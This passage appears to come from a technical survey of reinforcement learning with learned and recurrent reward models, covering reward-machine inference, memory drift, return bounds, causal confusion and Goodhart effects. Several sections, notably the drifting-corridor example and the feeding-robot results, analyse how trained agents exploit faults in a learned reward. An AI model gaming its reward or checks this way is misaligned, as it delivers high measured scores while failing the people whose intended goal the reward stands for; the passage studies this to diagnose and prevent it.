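steps, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and $|A|$ the number of states in the true machine. For the corridor's three cells and a machine with the states "no key", "key" and "end", this is 63 steps. For an office with 9 by 12 cells it is more than $10^{33}$. The condition ensures that episodes are long enough to expose any difference between two machines, and real tasks need much less. In the office experiments, episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

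Finding a smallest machine is also computationally hard, because the corresponding decision problem is NP-complete. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues instead used a fast method that builds a tree of all the recorded event sequences and merges branches as long as the result agrees with the data. The convergence proof does not cover this method. They ran every task ten times and compared their method with two alternatives, Q-learning with a record of which events had occurred so far and a hierarchical method with neural networks.

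| Domain | Steps per episode | Steps until the method was optimal | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by right-of-way rules | 100 | 100,000 | Near-zero reward for up to 2 million steps |
| Errands in an office, four tasks | 1,000 | 150,000 | 60% of optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Crafting in a Minecraft-like world, four tasks | 400 | 400,000 | 50% of optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

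The learned machine has an advantage in the driving task, where a car on an ordinary road must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection. The record of past events shows only whether the car has ever stopped, not whether it has stopped at the current intersection. Q-learning with this record therefore lacked information it needed, and more training could not have supplied it.

### When the observed rewards are noisy

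The algorithm of Xu and colleagues treats every discrepancy as evidence that the machine is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of a 2022 paper, explains that this fails when rewards vary randomly. Suppose the reward for the treasure varies randomly between 0.9 and 1.1. If the agent repeats the same moves and receives 1.03 once and 0.96 another time, no deterministic machine fits both episodes. If the second episode included a detour to R, a machine can fit both, but only by adding states that make the reward depend on the detour. Every new episode can add more such states.

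A stochastic reward machine gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Corazza and colleagues assume a known bound $\varepsilon_c$ on how far a reward can lie from its average. An episode counts as a counterexample only if some reward lies further than $\varepsilon_c$ from the average the machine predicts. The algorithm first tries to repair the machine by adjusting these averages, and searches for a machine with a different structure only if that fails. With $\varepsilon_c = 0.1$, a single average near 1 explains rewards of both 1.03 and 0.96, so the machine does not grow.

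The learned machine provably ends up with the right average rewards, so the agent converges to an optimal policy. The proof assumes that noise never hides a real difference between average rewards. This assumption would fail if the treasure gave a reward of exactly 0.98 after a detour and between 0.9 and 1.1 otherwise, because every reward would lie within 0.1 of an average of 1 even though the true averages differ.

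The experiments used two tasks, one about bringing ore to a market and one about a farming cycle. In both, the new algorithm learned the best policy, while the algorithm of Xu and colleagues kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time. A third method, which repeated each surprising episode many times and averaged the rewards, learned more slowly in the first task. It got stuck in the second because the agent seldom met the same sequence of events again. Without noise, all the methods did equally well.

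Even this algorithm resets all values after every counterexample, including those that only require adjusting the averages. In those cases the machine's states still mean the same thing, so learning could start from the old values.

Like the method of Rens and Raskin, both algorithms need a reward after each step. A recurrent reward model could supply these rewards for any trajectory, and a program could then infer a machine from them. The model's small errors would serve as the noise.

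### Remedies for a changing memory

Freezing the reward model removes the problem but gives up the benefit of fresh judgements. A programmer can recover some of that benefit by working in long rounds, each with a frozen reward model and a new policy trained from scratch, so that the memory's meaning never changes during a policy's lifetime. Ten rounds of policy training would take about 100 minutes for the navigation tasks of Early and colleagues, and about 20 hours for Lunar Lander.

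The programmer can also freeze only the memory, keeping $\delta$ and $h_0$ fixed after the first round and retraining only the small network that turns the memory and the current step into a reward. The policy's input and the augmented transitions then stay the same, and relabelling the stored rewards as in PEBBLE fully corrects the buffer. But the memory cannot learn to record anything new. If later judgements show that it matters whether the agent visited R before fetching the key, a memory that records only whether the agent has fetched the key cannot represent this. The dynamic variant of *RLAF* similarly keeps the automaton that ranks the behaviour fixed while refining the reward function and the policy in turn.

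A warm start continues training from the old weights instead of new random ones, as PEBBLE does with its reward model. This makes a sudden swap of codes unlikely, and the policy has to follow only a small change in each round. Small changes can still add up. If each round rotates a two-number memory by 5 degrees, every vector becomes its negative after 36 rounds. A policy that has trained throughout may have kept pace, but the memories stored with the oldest steps in its buffer now have the wrong sign. Penalizing changes to the memory over stored trajectories would slow the drift, but the reward model would fit its training data somewhat less well.

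A slow copy of the reward model, whose weights move a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at each update, could smooth the changes further. Many agents already use such a copy of the critic. If the policy reads its memory from a slow copy, its rewards should come from the same copy, because otherwise they may depend on events that the policy's memory does not record. Slow copies work only with warm starts. Without a warm start, retraining can reverse the sign of a unit, and the old and new weights then cancel when averaged. If the copy moves 0.5 per cent of the way at each update, they cancel completely after about 138 updates, and the unit then carries no information.

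Alignment translates the new memory into the old one. The program runs both reward models over the same stored episodes and finds the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that minimise

$$\sum \big\lVert W h_{\text{new}} + b - h_{\text{old}} \big\rVert^2.$$

For the swapped corridor, the solution is $h_{\text{old}} = 1 - h_{\text{new}}$. With the translated memory, the policy earns 0.81 again without further training. The remaining error also measures how much the memory has changed beyond a simple recoding.

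Translation alone would discard any information that only the new memory contains. To prevent this, the program can build the translation into the policy's first layer. If that layer computes $U h_{\text{old}} + c$, the program replaces $U$ with $UW$ and $c$ with $Ub + c$. The policy then behaves as before but receives the full new memory, so further training can use the additional information. The program must change the critic in the same way. No translation can recover information that is in the old memory but not the new one, though a policy trained on the new rewards should seldom need it.

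A policy with its own memory does not depend on the reward model's codes, so retraining the reward model changes only the policy's rewards. The policy must still learn to remember new things when the judgements start to depend on them. If it trains from a replay buffer, the memories stored there also go out of date, as Kapturowski and colleagues found. If only the critic receives the reward model's memory, the policy does not depend on that memory at run time, but the critic must still adapt to every change in it during training.

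Combining these remedies, with a warm start followed by a full rerun of the buffer and alignment built into the first layers, would deal with both stale data and weights trained on the old codes. Most of the evidence for the individual remedies comes from related settings.

| Remedy | Closest experimental evidence | With a memory-reading policy and a recurrent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the whole model | Early and colleagues, with oracle labels | Tested |
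| Freezing only the memory | *RLAF*, with a fixed automaton | Inferred |
| Warm start | Lee and colleagues, with a reward model that has no memory | Inferred |
| Slow copy | Soft actor-critic, for critics | Inferred |
| Rerunning the buffer | Relabelling by Lee and colleagues, burn-in by Kapturowski and colleagues | Inferred |
| Aligning memories | Transfer between equivalent machine states by Xu and colleagues | Inferred |
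| Finite machine | Xu and colleagues and Corazza and colleagues, with a reward observed at each step | Inferred, since a machine replaces the recurrent model |
| Policy's own memory | Kapturowski and colleagues, with rewards that do not change | Inferred |

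## Errors in the learned memory and what a policy makes of them

A policy that receives the environment state and a correct copy of the reward model's memory has all the information it needs to maximise the learned return. Whether it also gets a high true return depends on how closely the reward model matches the person or oracle it imitates, and adding the memory to the policy's input does not improve that match.

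### How far the two returns can differ

Suppose the learned and true rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step of every possible history. For any policy, the two expected returns then differ by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $J$ be the true return and $\hat J$ the learned return. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for $J$ and $\hat\pi$ the best for $\hat J$, then

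$$J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat J(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \hat J(\hat\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; J(\hat\pi) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The outer steps replace one return with the other, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher learned return than $\hat\pi$. Training on the learned reward therefore lowers the true return by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is already 2.

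The loss can be that large. Suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms and stays there forever. The true reward is 0.51 per step in the first room and 0.49 in the second, but the reward model gives 0.50 in both. An agent that happens to choose the second room loses 0.02 at every step, or 2 in total after discounting. Errors can also be harmless or even useful, as with the Lunar Lander agents that outperformed the oracle's agents.

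The condition is hard to check because it must hold for every history, while tests of a reward model average its error over recorded trajectories. In the Key task, the skip-connection model had a mean squared reward error of 0.001. A model that was wrong by 1 on one step in 1,000 and exactly right on the rest would have the same average. Its $\varepsilon$ would be 1 and the bound would be 200, twice the highest conceivable return in a 100-step episode.

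In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a low worst-case loss. But a model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with a high loss, mainly because optimisation takes the policy away from that data. How low the error must be depends on how often the data covers each situation. With a mean squared error of 0.001, the squared error can be as high as 0.1 in a situation that makes up 1 per cent of the steps, and as high as 1 in a situation that makes up 0.1 per cent.

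### Why errors in a memory last

An error in a recurrent reward model's memory can affect every later reward, whereas an error in a model without memory affects only the current step. If the memory wrongly records at step 10 that the agent has the key, and the agent then stays in the treasure zone, the model can give 90 undeserved points.

Small errors can also add up. Let $e_n$ be the distance after $n$ steps between the model's memory and the memory it should have. If each update multiplies the existing error by $\lambda$ and adds at most $\eta$, then

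$$e_n \le \eta\,(1 + \lambda + \cdots + \lambda^{n-1}).$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, it can reach 1, the distance between "no key" and "key" in the corridor, after 100 steps. With $\lambda = 1.05$, it can reach 1 after 37 steps. Remembering the key for a whole episode requires a $\lambda$ close to 1, so the memory also retains errors about the key.

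A network can avoid this if its updates pull the memory back towards one of two stable values. Small errors then disappear, but an error large enough to cross the boundary between the values becomes permanent. Training encourages this behaviour only in situations that appear in the data, and errors have more time to build up in an episode longer than any training trajectory.

A memory that holds probabilities can drift when it counts repeated readings as independent evidence, as can happen with the event recogniser in a neural reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the probability of having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96 while the agent stays in one cell.

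### The memory that drifted

Early and colleagues found a lasting error when they tested their best reward model for the Key task on trajectories written by hand. In one trajectory, the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there until the episode ends, for a true return of 0. The model's memory starts in the region for "in the treasure zone, no key" but gradually drifts into the region for "in the treasure zone, with key". From then on, the model gives rewards as if the agent had the key.

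They suspect that the way they sampled the training data caused this. When they sorted random trajectories by outcome for this task, they used three classes:

| Class | Largest share of the data |
|---|---|
| Never fetched the key | 25% |
| Fetched the key but did not reach the treasure afterwards | 25% |
| Reached the treasure after fetching the key | 50% |

No class was reserved for agents that visited the treasure without the key, so the data probably contained very few long visits by such agents. Time in the treasure zone therefore correlated with having the key, and a model that treated it as a sign of having the key lost little accuracy. In another handwritten trajectory, the agent passed briefly through the treasure zone before fetching the key, and the memory correctly continued to show that it had no key. The researchers suggest that a fourth class might have reduced the problem.

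This was a probe of the reward model, not an exploit that a trained agent discovered. Agents trained on the skip-connection models did well in the Key task according to the oracle.

### How an agent could learn to cause the drift

Suppose the agent in the corridor can also stay at R, and the learned memory is faulty, so that each step that ends at R without the key adds 0.3 to it. The reward model gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode once the agent is at R with a memory above 0.5. An agent that goes right and then stays for one step gets this reward on its second move, for a learned return of 0.9. Fetching the key takes three moves, for a learned return of 0.81. The optimal policy for the learned reward therefore waits at R, and its true return is 0.

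An agent that receives the memory can learn this with ordinary one-step updates. The first time it happens to stay at R, the critic raises the value of staying at $(R, 0.3)$. Later updates raise the value of going right from $(M, 0)$. If the agent had already learned to fetch the key, switching to this behavior would raise its learned return from 0.81 to 0.9 and lower its true return from 0.81 to 0.

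The fault does no harm if exploiting it takes too long. If each step at R adds only 0.1, the memory passes 0.5 on the sixth move and the learned return is 0.59, so fetching the key is still better. This may be why the Key agents behaved well. An agent that fetched the key at once could earn about 90 points in 100 steps, so agents had little to gain by waiting for the memory to drift.

### Whether hiding the memory helps

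Hiding the memory from the policy does not help in the faulty corridor. It could help if the agent had to wait in one place for the memory to change and then collect the reward somewhere else, because the policy would be unable to tell when the memory had drifted far enough. The table gives the returns of the policies that are best for the learned reward.

| Added to the memory per step at R | Policy's input | Learned return | True return |
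|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Cell and memory | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Cell only | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Cell and memory | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | Cell only | 0.64 | 0.29 |

Going right and staying there requires no memory, so a memoryless policy can exploit the faster drift just as well. With the slower drift, hiding the memory from the policy causes the exploitation, because the policy can no longer fetch the key efficiently and waiting at R becomes worthwhile by comparison. The best memoryless policy goes right about 60 per cent of the time at M and always stays at R.

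In experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues (*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, 2024), agents received probabilities over the states of a reward machine but trained on the true rewards. In one task, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but could not tell gold from worthless pyrite. The simplest way of updating the probabilities treated every dig as independent. If a cell had a 30 per cent chance of containing gold, the estimated probability that the robot had gold rose to 51 per cent after two digs there, although the second dig could not find anything new. The trained agents dug repeatedly in the same cells before going to the depot.

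In another task, an agent had to make sure three kitchen chores were done. Each had a one-in-three chance of being done already, which the agent could check only by entering the kitchen. The faulty update applied this chance afresh at every step, so after 10 steps outside it gave each chore a 98 per cent chance of being done. The agents wandered outside and left the chores undone. The drift earned them no reward, but it misled them by making a dirty kitchen look clean in their input.

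In both tasks, the problem was solved when a model estimated the reward machine's state from the whole history. Agents with this better memory did about as well as those that received the true state. Recurrent agents that received no information about the machine's state made little progress. These results favour correcting the memory over hiding it, although they do not cover the case where the memory also determines the reward.

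The design of Parac and colleagues comes closer, because the same probabilities determine the reward and form part of the policy's input. They report that double counting repeated evidence made little practical difference. Their agents solved most of the tasks, including some with sensors that were wrong 20 per cent of the time. But the system also received a reliable signal of when an episode had ended and whether the agent had succeeded, and it relearned its machine when the probabilities conflicted with that signal too often. A reward model trained once on human judgements and then frozen has no such check.

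Errors built up when three sensors were noisy at once. Even with a correct handwritten machine, each step added a small probability that the task was already complete, which could end the episode early. A learned machine in which this probability grew more slowly gave better results.

### Causal confusion

Early and colleagues describe the drift in the Key task as causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the true cause of a reward. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained reward models without a recurrent memory on 52,326 preferences generated from the true reward, then trained one set of agents on the learned rewards and another on the true rewards.

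| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | −43 | −6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | −27 | 129 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | −47 | 248 | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were higher for the bad policies than for the good ones, so the policy training had worked and the errors were in the reward models. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The model gave more reward for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance becomes negative behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head and beyond. As in the Key task, the data seldom contained the situation that would have exposed the mistake.

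The scratching task also depends on the past, because a scratch counts only if the contact point has moved far enough since the previous contact. The reward model failed to learn this rule even though it received the relevant information about the previous step. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched.

Withholding information from the reward model also reduced success. When the feeding model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Agents trained on this model succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the model could observe the food. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the same limited view, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to carry out the task.

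A recurrent reward model can avoid some of these failures because it can infer missing information from the past. But it can also pick up more misleading signals, such as the time spent in a zone or the route the agent took. More varied data would help separate these signals from the real causes, as would retraining the reward model on judgements of what the trained agent does. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses the reasons people give for their preferences to isolate the part of a trajectory's features that explains each preference. This consistently reduced causal confusion in two sets of experiments. In the Key task, a reason such as "it never picked up the key" would identify the cause directly.

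### Too much optimisation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* shows that in many environments, optimising an imperfect reward raises the true return up to a point and then lowers it. It derives a rule for stopping training early enough to avoid the decline. The faulty corridor follows this pattern if the agent learns to fetch the key before it discovers the drift.

Tien and colleagues tried to keep the policy near the reward model's training data by penalizing it for leaving. They estimated the penalty with another learned network, which the agents also exploited, and performance got even worse. Starting again with a new policy is also risky, because learned rewards can fail when researchers reuse them to train policies from random starting weights, as McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

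None of these experiments measures how the true return changes as an agent optimises a recurrent reward model whose memory it can see. A good first test would be to train agents on the Key task for much longer, using the reward model that drifted, with and without the model's memory in their input, and plot the learned and true returns together. Moving the key further from the treasure would increase the incentive to exploit the drift.

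### Whether to serve a biased judge

The gaps between learned and true return discussed so far come from faults in the reward model. But if a judge follows the peak-end rule, the model may reproduce the judgements perfectly and still lead to behaviour that seems wrong. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should then maximise the reward with the bias or without it, and leave the question to people with more relevant expertise.

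Under the peak-end rule, a series of discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8 scores 8, the average of the worst and last ratings. An agent that could prolong the experience might add ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which would lower the score to 4.5 but raise the total discomfort from 15 to 25.

One argument for serving the bias is that people live with their memories much longer than with the experience itself. Early and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans holidays and learns from customers' star ratings. A customer may be glad to have spent most of the budget on one wonderful day and a good ending, even if the other days were dull. Most participants in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the longer trial, and an agent that overruled such choices would replace their idea of well-being with its designer's.

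On the other hand, the added discomfort is real, and the person might reject the choice after seeing both totals. Philosophers distinguish between what people want and what they want to want, and a bias may affect only the first. An agent can also exploit a bias much more thoroughly than would happen by chance, for instance by adding a mild ending to every unpleasant experience. If the judge is only watching clips of a robot, nobody has the memories that the first argument depends on, so the bias is an error in the labels and there is little reason to optimize for it.

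Early and colleagues argue that the reward model should represent the bias whichever answer one prefers. A model without a memory can fit a higher score for 2-5-8-4 than for 2-5-8 only by giving a positive reward for a discomfort of 4. An agent trained on it would seek out that discomfort even when nothing worse had come before. A model with a memory can avoid this mistake.

Overall judgements are not enough to remove the bias, because a biased judge and one who sincerely cares most about peaks and endings could give the same labels. Ratings collected during the experience would help to tell the two apart. If the designer chose to minimise the plain sum of those ratings, the policy would no longer need a memory of the peak, provided that each rating depended only on the current state and action.
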